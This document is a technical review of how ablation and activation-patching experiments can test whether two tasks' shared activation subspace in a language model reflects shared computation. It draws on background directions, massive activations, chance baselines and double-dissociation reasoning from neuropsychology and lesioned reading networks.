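# Ablation and patching tests of whether a shared activation subspace carries shared computation

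## The question, and the tools for testing it

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a long list of numbers, its activation. A stack of layers revises these numbers, and the model uses the final numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the activations between layers. They often find that activations recorded during different tasks, such as solving arithmetic problems and answering questions about everyday physics, vary partly along the same directions.

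Activations for tasks A and B can vary along common directions, and deleting those directions can make the model worse at both, without A and B sharing a computation. At least three different situations would produce these two observations. *DecodeShare* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a subspace that all the tasks engage, because if many behaviours run on one set of internal features, the reuse should appear as such a subspace. Establishing that tasks share a computation would be useful, since anyone who wants to change one behaviour needs to know which others will change with it.

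One possibility is shared computation, in which the model works something out, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and both tasks use the result. Deleting the directions that hold the result makes it unavailable to both tasks.

Another possibility is that the subspace is a shared container. Both tasks store something along the same directions but in different codes, much as two programs can use one memory register for unrelated values. Deleting the subspace erases both values, so both tasks fail even though they have no step in common.

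The remaining possibility is that the overlap consists of background directions, which are active on almost any input and needed for almost any task. Ablating them would make A and B fail together, but only because it would make nearly every task fail. Mechanistic Validity's *E10 — Cross-Task Overlap*, an entry in an online catalogue of interpretability tests, warns that a measured intersection may be only "background" of this kind.

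Deleting the overlap and measuring performance on tasks A and B cannot distinguish these cases. Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem when a single lesion impaired two abilities in a patient. They looked for double dissociations, in which one lesion impairs the first ability more than the second and another lesion does the reverse. In a language model, researchers can also test a task that should not need the supposed computation, or copy the activations in the overlap from one task to the other. The results of all these tests depend on how researchers find the overlap and how they change it.

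### The residual stream and task subspaces

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write the update as

h(new) = h(old) + F(h(old)),

where F stands for everything one layer computes. The layer does not replace the vector; it adds to it. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, describes the layers as "reading" from the stream by linear projection and "writing" to it by addition. Every layer therefore works on the same d numbers, with d equal to 4,096 in many mid-sized models. Some overlap between tasks is only to be expected in a channel that everything has to pass through.

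A direction in the stream is a vector of length 1, and k mutually perpendicular directions span a k-dimensional subspace. If the columns of a matrix Q are those directions, then QQᵀh is the part of the activation h that lies inside the subspace. A task subspace is a small subspace estimated to vary with one task or to matter to it. Researchers estimate it in three main ways, which do not identify the same thing.

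Principal component analysis finds the directions along which recorded activations vary most. Shao and colleagues subtract each task's average activation, pool the recordings from all tasks and compute the principal components. The method needs no hypothesis about the task, but because it selects directions only by variance, it can find directions that no later layer uses.

Contrasts between paired prompts are more selective. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, write pairs in which one prompt elicits a behaviour and the other suppresses it, subtract the two activations at the last token, and keep the top few components of the differences. Subtracting removes what the two prompts share but keeps any unintended difference between them. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, controls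 for such differences more tightly by having the model process the same response twice, once after an instruction that presents the speaker as reckless and once after one that presents the speaker as cautious. The response tokens are identical, so any difference in their activations must come from the instruction.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation space to select directions by their causal effect. The researcher first guesses a variable that the network might compute. Gradient descent then looks for a rotation in which copying a few coordinates from one run to another changes the output as a change in that variable should. This method comes closest to finding what the model uses, but the optimiser will exploit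 any direction that gives the desired output.

### Measuring the overlap

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. In practice, the angles can be computed without a search. Björck and Golub showed that if U and V hold orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles.

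*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two planes in three-dimensional space. One plane contains the first and second axes, and the other contains the first axis and the direction (0, 1/2, √3/2). The matrix UᵀV has singular values 1 and 1/2, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The planes share the first axis and are tilted 60 degrees apart around it.

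To get a single number, Sharma and colleagues average the squared cosines:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k,

where k is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The two planes score (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625. The score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces. As *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out for subspaces of unequal size, a score of 1 means that the larger contains the smaller. Not everybody squares the cosines. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model handles months, weekdays and other cyclic concepts, averages them as they are, which gives higher numbers for the same geometry.

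The two planes in the example must share at least a line. Two subspaces of dimensions kA and kB in general position in a d-dimensional space intersect in a subspace of dimension max(0, kA + kB − d). For two planes in three dimensions, that is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. For two 50-dimensional task subspaces in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, kA + kB − d is far below zero, so they generically intersect only at the origin. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) gives the dimension of the intersection as the number of principal angles that are exactly zero. Even if two tasks truly shared a direction, estimates from finite samples would each be slightly off, and the smallest angle would come out at a few degrees instead of zero.

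"The shared subspace" always depends on a tolerance. The experimenter has to decide how close two directions must be to count as one, say within 20 degrees, and then whether to delete A's version, B's version or something halfway between. Mechanistic Validity defines an overlap coefficient as the dimension of the intersection divided by the dimension of the smaller subspace. Taken literally, this is zero for almost any pair of small estimated subspaces, so its value in practice reflects the cutoff. Shao and colleagues avoid angles by starting from one set of pooled components, but they still need a threshold. By default, a component counts as shared if it carries at least a thousandth of each task's variance within the pooled subspace. Changing that threshold enough can make nearly all components count as shared, or almost none.

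An overlap score also means little without its chance level. Take a unit vector in one 50-dimensional subspace and choose axes such that the other subspace consists of the first 50. The squares of the vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1. If the subspaces are random, symmetry gives each square an average of 1/4,096, and the first 50 together average

k/d = 50/4,096 ≈ 0.012.

That is the expected overlap score. Even the closest pair of directions in two such subspaces is typically about 77 degrees apart. The baseline depends on the formula used. For 16-dimensional subspaces of the same stream, the mean squared cosine is about 0.004 by chance, while the mean unsquared cosine is roughly 0.05.

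Real subspaces easily exceed chance overlap, so exceeding it is a weak test. Nadaf compared four-dimensional persona subspaces from four unrelated subject areas in a stream of 5,120 dimensions. Their average overlap was 0.513, about 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. But subspaces for a contrast in writing style, extracted in the same way, overlapped even more across the same areas, at 0.801. Random subspaces are equally likely to point in any direction, while a trained model uses some directions more than others. A score far above k/d therefore rules out coincidence but none of the three explanations. Overlap with other tasks is a more informative baseline.

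### Removing a subspace

Projection ablation deletes the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace and lets the remaining layers run on what is left:

h′ = h − QQᵀh.

This is zero ablation, because the component inside the subspace becomes zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average value over a reference set of inputs. With μ for the average activation,

h′ = h − QQᵀ(h − μ).

Resampled ablation uses r, the activation from another randomly drawn input, instead of μ, and averages the effect on the output over many draws.

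*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model because there is no reason to expect a component to be neutral at zero. One can think of a component as a constant part plus a part that changes with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes, while mean ablation removes only the part that changes.

A two-dimensional stream is enough to show the difference. In this example, four inputs produce the activations (19, 2), (21, −1), (20, 1) and (20, −2), with mean (20, 0). The first coordinate is large and nearly constant, and the inputs differ mostly in the second. The table shows what happens when the first coordinate of (21, −1) is ablated. Transformers typically rescale the vector to a roughly standard length before a layer uses it, so the last column gives the second coordinate divided by the vector's length.

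| First coordinate | Activation | Length | Second coordinate, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| left alone | (21, −1) | 21.02 | −0.048 |
| set to zero | (0, −1) | 1.00 | −1.000 |
| set to its mean | (20, −1) | 20.02 | −0.050 |
| resampled from (19, 2) | (19, −1) | 19.03 | −0.053 |

On these inputs the first coordinate stays between 19 and 21, and zeroing sets it to 0. Zeroing also multiplies the second coordinate that the next layer receives by about 21, although the experimenter did not mean to change it. Mean replacement leaves both coordinates close to their original values.

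Real models contain such constants. Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B has up to four enormous activations at fixed places in the stream. The largest averages about 2,557, while a typical activation is around 0.2. When they set these four to zero, the model's perplexity (its error in predicting text, where lower is better) rose from 5.47 to infinity on one standard corpus, and its average accuracy on five question sets fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the same four to their means, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. The effect of zeroing varies between models. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on more models and found that zeroing raised perplexity from 7.26 to over 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B. They found no clear sign that would predict which models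 zeroing would badly damage.

If the subspace shared by A and B includes such a constant, zeroing the subspace will ruin performance on both tasks whatever they compute, so the damage would not show that they share computation.

Mean ablation can set a component to a value it never takes, such as 0 when the component is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resampled ablation both delete what varies across the chosen reference inputs and preserve what is constant across them. With two tasks, a separate mean for each preserves the information about which task the model is doing, while a pooled mean deletes that too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled option because it uses only values that do occur, although a resampled component can still be inconsistent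 with the rest of the activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces the component with the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

### Patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value recorded on another, deliberately chosen input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves an activation from a run on the Louvre prompt, writes it over the same activation in a run on the Colosseum prompt, and measures how far the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. Ablating that activation would do damage if it carried any information the model needed, including that the text is English. The patch changes only what differs between the prompts, which is the landmark.

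To patch a subspace, one copies only the component inside it. With s for the activation from the source run,

h′ = h + QQᵀ(s − h).

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the choice of directions matters. A tiny network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input pair by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is "false"; (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28, so the output is "true". Suppose we want to change only the first input in the (0, 1) run to its value in the (1, 1) run, which should make the output "true". Copying the first hidden unit gives 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the output is still "false". If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, we get 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is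 "true". This works because the network represents the first input along a direction that involves both hidden units.

Patching can run either way between a normal prompt and an altered one. Putting altered values into the normal run tests, as ablation does, whether the model needs the original values to maintain its behaviour. Putting normal values into the altered run tests whether they suffice to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If an output requires two parts together, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not recover it. If either part is enough alone, corrupting just one has no effect. Language models contain backup parts that compensate after an ablation, so a model that can still perform a task without a subspace may normally use that subspace for it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability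 Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to calling a successfully patched component "the" mechanism, since other pathways may suffice equally well.

Ablating the overlap between the subspaces of tasks A and B tests whether both tasks need something that lies there. Patching can test whether the contents mean the same thing in both. If A and B store grammatical number in the same code, then patching "plural" from a run of A into a run of B should make B continue as if its own subject were plural. If they use the same subspace but different codes, the patch should produce no such orderly change. The patched activation has to come from the other task for this test to work. The transfer test in Mechanistic Validity instead learns a subspace on A and then swaps values between two runs of B. Failure on that test is informative, but success shows only that B keeps its variable somewhere in A's subspace,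 so tasks that share a subspace but use different codes would also pass.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a successful patch can also mislead. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation differs between two inputs but has no effect on later layers, while the second never varies on natural inputs but would affect the output if it did. If the two activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), patching from the second input into the first along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, −1). The patch moves the second coordinate from 0 to −1, which changes the output through a route that the model never uses on natural inputs.

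How often this happens is disputed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution, though this is not always harmful. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models extra pathways that stay inactive on every test prompt. When learned rotations were trained on a pronoun task with the more visible kinds of pathway present, 81 to 100% of their successes depended mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen could trace at most 0.8% of successful interventions to abnormal activity in individual downstream units. But in Qwen2.5-7B, when they excluded the main directions from the search, about 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement depended on such activity. Their detector is unreliable when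 every unit stays within its normal range, so the low figures do not show that the method is safe. The results suggest that the risk is greatest when an optimiser chooses the subspace, so a direction found by learned rotation needs more checking than one found by simply contrasting prompts.

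## What unrelated texts have in common in the residual stream

An overlap between two tasks' activation subspaces means little unless we know how much the subspaces of any two texts overlap. In the LessWrong forum post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, the pseudonymous tailcalled (2024) tried to measure this in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

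### The text-intersection experiment

The method starts from a text the model has written. tailcalled recorded the vectors at every layer and token, stacked them into one matrix and computed its singular value decomposition, which orders perpendicular directions by how much of the recorded activation lies along them. With P for the projection onto the first n directions, each layer could then write only inside them:

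h(new) = h(old) + P F(h(old)).

Keeping all 4,096 directions leaves the model's output unchanged, while keeping fewer usually lowers the probability it gives the original text. A binary search finds the number of directions, n, at which the clipped model gives the text the same probability as the intact model, and those n directions count as the text's subspace. A short text on the meaning of life needed 1,886 directions, a list of English–French translations 2,518, a congratulatory message 2,696, and a passage on relativity 3,329.

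Clipping damaged the grammar more than the subject matter. When restricted to the 1,886 directions, the model continued the meaning-of-life prompt with "to find happy" and a string of fragments. With no prompt, it still wrote about being happy, whereas the intact model mostly produces maths exercises. tailcalled suspected that the clipping had removed grammatical skills that the short text didn't use, and looked for directions needed for every text.

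To count shared dimensions, tailcalled added up the squared cosines of the principal angles between two texts' subspaces. For random subspaces of dimensions kA and kB in a d-dimensional space, the expected sum is kA × kB / d. For the meaning-of-life text and the translation list, that is 1,886 × 2,518 / 4,096, or about 1,159 dimensions. The sum for every pair among the four texts was within about 1% of the random prediction. Texts on unrelated subjects share a thousand dimensions or more because their subspaces are so large.

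Even a match this close does not rule out a common core. Suppose two 2,000-dimensional subspaces share 30 directions and are otherwise random. The expected sum is 30 + 1,970²/4,066 ≈ 984, only 0.8% above the 977 expected for fully random subspaces, so 30 directions needed for every text would be hard to detect with this test.

A larger run does point to such a core. tailcalled had the model write 1,291 texts without prompts and estimated how many of them used each direction. The counts, read off a plot, ran from about 625 to nearly all 1,291. With random subspaces, every count would have been within about 40 of the average, so these subspaces were not random, although the post's title suggests they were. tailcalled instead stressed that even the least-used direction served about half of the texts, and concluded that the model has no directions reserved for one domain. But most of the texts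 were maths problems, so a direction reserved for arithmetic would have looked universal. tailcalled called the work a null result from a few days' fiddling and noted that pooling all layers may have blurred it. Later studies have identified several things that such a core would contain.

### The common mean and the first token

Activations from unrelated texts share a mean component. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) kept this mean and tested how little else a model needs to judge whether short syllogisms are valid. In Qwen3-8B, they replaced every activation h at layer 22 with μ + QQᵀ(h − μ), where μ is the mean over neutral text and Q holds two learned directions. In Gemma-4-12B, one direction at layer 21 was enough. Averaged over the two models, accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 0.99 on three test sets, close to the intact models' accuracy.

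Two directions is far fewer than 1,886, but Kean and Boix-Adsera clipped only one layer, chose directions by their effect on the output and asked for a one-digit answer. They also kept the mean in every run, so their result does not show how much removing it would hurt performance. Principal component analysis on centred data ignores the mean, so a shared mean does not inflate overlap measured that way, but it does matter when researchers zero a subspace.

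Some of the residual stream's constant content is in a few coordinates with enormous values. Setting those values to zero ruined LLaMA2-7B's performance (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the origin of these extreme values, or spikes. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produce a spike when they come first in the text, but they rarely do so elsewhere. One or two early blocks write the spikes, the stream carries them through the middle layers, and late blocks cancel them. After the model rescales them, the vectors of all spike tokens are nearly identical.

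The spikes help create attention sinks. An attention head must distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can attend to, and many heads put much of that weight on the first token regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested the connection in LLaMA3 8B by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. No sinks formed at any depth, and the activations no longer collapsed towards a few directions in the middle of the network.

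Models can work without spikes if they are trained to do so from the start. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with an extra normalisation step, the largest spike fell from 3,818 to 520, perplexity improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8, and the sinks hardly changed. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports better performance on several tasks after letting the spike tokens' vectors vary more. The collapse after zeroing spikes therefore reflects how a particular model was trained.

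Spikes can dominate a subspace chosen by variance. With roughly the proportions found in LLaMA2-7B, one coordinate in a 100-token text might be 2,557 at the first token and about 0 elsewhere, while the other 4,095 coordinates each have a standard deviation of about 0.2. The variance of the spike coordinate is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 2,557² ≈ 64,700, and the total variance of all the others is about 164. A principal component analysis over all tokens would return the spike as the leading component for every text, so any two tasks would appear to share it. Recording only the last token of each prompt mostly avoids this problem. Similarly, a search for shared model components can turn up an attention head that only feeds a sink.

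The spike also signals position, since it depends far more on where a token is than on which token it is. Llama models encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention step rather than by adding a separate position vector to the stream, so results from deleting the first-token spike do not apply to position signals in general.

### Frequent words and answer labels

Near the output, some coordinates have extreme values on most inputs, rather than at only a few tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found between 4 and 38 of them in the last layer of each of eight models. Setting these coordinates to zero lowered next-word accuracy on 50,000 Wikipedia fragments from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B, but barely changed it in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. When they kept only these coordinates,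 most of the models predicted little besides punctuation and words like "the" and "in". The coordinates push predictions towards common words, which is a sensible default for almost any text. Zeroing also removes each coordinate's average value, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. Macocco and colleagues did not test this by replacing the values with their means.

Unrelated tasks can also share directions near the output because they use the same answer labels. Kean and Boix-Adsera asked for "1" if a syllogism was valid and "2" if it was not. At the last layer they tested in Qwen, deleting the two directions learned for syllogisms reduced accuracy on two-option general-knowledge questions to 0% when the options were labelled 1 and 2, but accuracy did not fall when they were labelled A and B. In Gemma, all formats lost some accuracy, but the difference between labels remained.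 If the researchers had tested only the 1 and 2 labels, logic and general knowledge would have seemed to share much more than an answer format. At layer 22, by contrast, deleting Qwen's two syllogism directions reduced logic accuracy to chance and largely spared general knowledge in either format.

### The prediction direction and the variation around it

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, describes the stream relative to its output. To score each vocabulary token i, a model takes the dot product of the final activation h with that token's unembedding vector uᵢ:

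scoreᵢ = uᵢᵀh.

The prediction is the highest-scoring token, and the prediction direction is that token's unembedding vector scaled to length 1. Guda subtracts each activation's component along this direction, then computes the principal components of the remainders across prompts. The strongest few components form one group, and the next strongest form a second. The prediction direction and these two groups make up the "prediction interface", and everything else is the complement.

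Guda counts effective dimensions with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. Three components with variances 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2 effective dimensions, because one of them dominates. The constrained prompts were 14 questions in 16 wordings each, all with one-token answers. Across ten instruction-tuned models, the two groups averaged 4.0 and 10.5 effective dimensions. Adding 1 for the prediction direction gives about 15.5. No model reached 20, and the interface did not grow with model width. The complement spans thousands of directions, but its variation was concentrated enough to give only 33 to 65 effective dimensions.

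The figure of fewer than 20 depends on these prompts as well as on the models. On open-ended story openings, the strongest group alone rose from 4.0 to 13.6 effective dimensions, and Guda attributes the difference to how much the prompts require a model to distinguish. Guda ranks the groups by variance, so "proximity" to the prediction does not refer to their angle to the prediction direction, which lies about 84 degrees from the main axes of variation on the constrained prompts. Guda also did not test whether starting from a random direction would produce the same ordering. The safer reading is that a few strong directions separate the prompts, with a broader band of weaker variation around them.

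Guda also disturbed these directions while the models continued the story openings. At every step, Guda applied a random rotation at about 70% of the network's depth, which scrambled the activation inside a chosen subspace without changing its length. Scrambling the 12 strongest directions changed the kind of response, for example from telling the story to giving writing advice, in 42.3% of outputs, compared with 1.5% for 12 random directions. Scrambling did the most damage in the complement, along the directions that change most from one generated token to the next. Scrambling up to 64 of those made 92.3% of outputs incoherent, compared with 2.1% for the random control. These directions fit the definition of background directions well, since the models could hardly continue a text without them.

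### Why a random subspace is too weak a control

Studies of task overlap often use random subspaces as their baseline. *Arithmetic in the Wild* drew 1,000 random pairs for its comparison, and Sharma and colleagues report that their behaviour subspaces overlap far more than a random baseline. This baseline is easy to exceed because small random subspaces of such a large residual stream hardly overlap.

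A handful of background directions is enough to clear it. Suppose the 50-dimensional subspaces of two tasks have five such directions in common and are otherwise random. Their overlap score is

(5 + 45²/4,091) / 50 ≈ 0.11,

nine times the chance level of 0.012, although the tasks have nothing of their own in common. Five shared directions would have disappeared in tailcalled's 2,000-dimensional subspaces. Small subspaces chosen for high variance make them conspicuous, because variance is what selects them in the first place.

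The variance-based subspaces of almost any two tasks should therefore overlap more than the random baseline. Shao and colleagues found that their pooled subspace was already close to its final form after a few tasks, which is consistent with most tasks varying along the same leading directions. A stricter baseline is the overlap between tasks that have no plausible step in common. Nadaf made a similar comparison between persona contrasts and style contrasts.

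Random directions are just as weak a control for ablation. In the last-layer experiment by Macocco and colleagues, zeroing the extreme coordinates lowered several models' accuracy by 8 points or more, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed it by more than 0.1%. That gap does not show that Wikipedia fragments share a special computation. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, a random direction carries on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so a fair control has to remove as much of the activation as ablating the overlap does.

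### Deleting the background first

Projecting out an estimated background before measuring overlap can also remove shared computation, because a shared computation may be reused across many tasks, just as the background is. Sharma and colleagues use a similar projection when they remove directions aligned with the model's decision. Suppose a model computes whether a statement is true, writes the result along one direction, and uses it in tasks A, B and twenty others. A background estimated from many tasks would include that direction. Projecting it out would leave A and B with no overlap, although they share the kind of step the researcher was looking for.

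The loss can also be partial. If the result's direction lies 45 degrees from a background direction, removing the background direction deletes half of the result's squared length. At 30 degrees, it deletes three quarters.

The answer labels in Qwen show that where to draw the line depends partly on what one wants to know. Logic and general-knowledge questions in that experiment shared a real step, choosing between "1" and "2", but that step is uninteresting for a study of reasoning. Kean and Boix-Adsera exposed it by changing the labels, without deleting anything. They also suggest subtracting a core common to many tasks from the logic subspace to isolate what only logic needs. They have not tried this, and it would remove any general-purpose step in logic along with the background.

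Any overlap that remains after the subtraction must include something other than the background that was removed. But the subtraction can also remove a computation that many tasks use, so an overlap that disappears was not necessarily background.

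## Double dissociation in patients and in a lesioned reading network

Neuropsychologists infer how the healthy mind is organised from the abilities that people lose after brain damage. They cannot choose where the damage falls, and they rarely know exactly how well a patient performed beforehand. They have therefore argued for decades about which patterns of loss support which conclusions, and most of that argument also applies to ablation experiments.

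### Opposite deficits in two readers

Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. People with it misread words as others with a similar meaning, reading "forest" as "tree", for example, and usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words correctly but 13% of abstract words. Neuropsychologists call such a gap between two abilities a single dissociation.

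PW's trouble with abstract words does not show that PW has damage to a separate system for them, because abstract words might just be harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk normally but cannot run. Both activities use the knee, but running puts more strain on it. Similarly, a patient who has lost long-term memory but kept short-term memory may have damage to a single system that both kinds of memory use, but that long-term memory relies on more heavily.

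A patient with the reverse deficit makes this explanation much less likely. Plaut and Shallice (1991) describe CAV, the only known exception at the time to the usual advantage for concrete words, in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*. CAV could not read "milk" or "tree" but could read "applause" and "evidence", and read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. PW and CAV together form a double dissociation. If abstract words were harder at every level of damage to a single system, no amount of damage would make them easier to read than concrete words.

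However, the amount of damage could change which task is harder. Suppose two tasks depend on the same resource. A mildly injured patient scores 80% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, while a badly injured patient scores 20% and 40%. The patients have opposite weaknesses, but the mildly injured patient is better at both tasks, so the amount of damage can explain all four scores. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a resource artefact.

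We can check for a double dissociation by comparing the patients on each task. PW read more of the concrete words than CAV (67% against 36%), but CAV read more of the abstract words (55% against 13%). If reading both kinds of word depended on a single resource, and having more of it never made reading worse, the patient with more of it would do at least as well as the other on both.

The same check suits ablation experiments, where a ten-point loss of accuracy on one task may not be equivalent to a ten-point loss on another. Researchers can test which of two ablations harms task A more and which harms task B more, without putting the tasks on a common scale.

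### Why a joint loss is weaker evidence

Neuropsychologists call it an association when one lesion impairs two abilities. They trust associations less than double dissociations because one injury can damage neighbouring regions with unrelated functions. A stroke, for example, can damage any tissue the blocked artery supplied. A later patient who has lost only one of the two abilities would show that they can be impaired separately.

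Showing that the model gets worse at tasks A and B when their shared subspace is deleted is an association argument. Background directions correspond to the neighbouring tissue. Some may lie inside the estimated overlap, and others may be close enough that the ablation weakens them too. The problem may be worse than in patients, because a search for directions common to A and B favours directions that serve nearly every task, whereas the location of a stroke does not depend on how many abilities the tissue serves.

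Associations can still be informative. Patients who make errors of meaning when reading almost always make visual errors too, such as reading "sword" as "words", and older box-and-arrow models of reading did not explain why. Hinton and Shallice trained a small network to map spelling to meaning, and lesions at almost every site produced both kinds of error. An association that recurs wherever the lesion is made is hard to attribute to damage in neighbouring tissue. Repeating an ablation at several layers of a language model gives weaker evidence, because the residual stream can carry the same background directions through all of them.

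### Plaut's reading network

Plaut and Shallice extended this work with a network that reads 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. The words come in pairs, one concrete and one abstract, that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role".

In the network's direct pathway, 32 letter units feed 10 intermediate units, which feed 98 semantic units that each stand for a feature such as "living" or "has duration". The semantic units also exchange signals with 10 clean-up units, which over several cycles move a rough pattern of features towards a meaning the network has learned. A further network of similar design turns the meaning into sounds. Concrete words have 18.2 features on average and abstract words have 4.7, based on the theory that people can say more about a concrete thing, such as a rope, than about an abstract one, such as a role.

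Plaut and Shallice damaged one set of connections at a time by removing a random fraction of them, and made 50 different lesions for each set and level of severity. The table shows two of the average results beside the patients' scores.

| Reader | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |
| Network without 20% of its letter-to-intermediate connections | 53% | 25% |
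| Network without 70% of its semantic-to-clean-up connections | 28% | 43% |

The network shows the same double dissociation as the patients because abstract words activate fewer semantic units than concrete words. The clean-up units therefore have less information for correcting an abstract word, which depends mostly on the direct pathway. A concrete word gets more correction from the clean-up units, so damage to the direct pathway impairs it less, but losing most of the clean-up connections impairs it more. Milder damage to those connections affected both kinds of word about equally.

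Every word uses both pathways, so neither pathway is a module for one kind of word. Standard neuropsychological reasoning would still infer a separate module for each kind from the scores, as *Commentary on Thomas* observes. Plaut and Shallice acknowledge that they built in the difference in features that produces the effect, but they did not build in a separate processor for each kind of word.

In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) returned to this network and examined individual lesions of equal size. Damage to the direct pathway mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, and damage to the clean-up pathway mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. But Malharin and colleagues report that random damage to either pathway could also have the opposite effect. Two simulated patients with equally large lesions in the same pathway could therefore form a double dissociation,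 depending only on which connections each had lost. Plaut thought this cast doubt on conclusions drawn from single patients.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network, whose letter units connect directly to semantic units, which also connect to one another. They trained ten versions and damaged ten copies of each. Removing letter-to-meaning connections usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse. Removing connections among the semantic units hurt concrete words more. Part of that effect may come from measuring error as the distance between the network's output and the correct pattern of features, because words with more features can accumulate more error. Malharin and colleagues also counted a single copy showing each pattern as enough for a double dissociation, which can happen by chance.

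In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and argued that they were just the tails of a bell curve. Suppose lesions harm A and B equally on average, but the difference between the two losses varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Among 100 lesions, two or three would harm A at least 10 points more than B, and another two or three would do the reverse. Anyone who reported only those lesions would seem to have a clear double dissociation. Researchers who lesion a language model can avoid this problem by reporting every lesion they make, whereas neuropsychologists see only the patients who come to them.

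### What a double dissociation can establish

Bullinaria recounts that when Shallice defended the method in 1988, he listed several systems without separate modules that could also produce double dissociations, such as processing regions that partly overlap. But Shallice held that nobody had yet obtained a strong double dissociation from two lesions in a "properly distributed network", one that spreads the processing of each item over many units.

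Dunn and Kirsner argued in the same year that a double dissociation does not in general justify inferring separate modules. Separate modules would produce the pattern, but so can other systems, such as Plaut's network. The check for resource artefacts can also fail, because it assumes that more of the resource never makes performance on either task worse. If extra capacity helped with one task and interfered with the other, a single resource could produce crossed scores.

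In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater tested Shallice's claim by damaging networks of different sizes that had learned both regular items, which followed a common rule, and irregular ones. In small networks, damage sometimes hurt the regular items more and sometimes the irregular ones, which looked like a double dissociation. In larger networks, damage hurt the irregular items more, and only a single dissociation remained.

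Size matters because each connection contributes more to the output in a small network. Suppose an output unit receives inputs of +8, −6 and +3. They add up to 5, and removing the first leaves −3, which reverses the answer. If the total of 5 came from 100 inputs of 0.05 instead, losing one would hardly change it. Bullinaria found that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid such accidents. Even in a large language model, deleting a few dominant directions, such as those of the spikes in LLaMA2-7B, can cause the same problem.

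Bullinaria later found that general damage to even a large, fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation if the irregular items are much more frequent in training than the regular ones, because frequency also protects items from damage. The type of damage also affects how quickly each kind of item fails. Researchers who compare two ablations should therefore use the same type for both and check whether one task's material is much more common in the training data.

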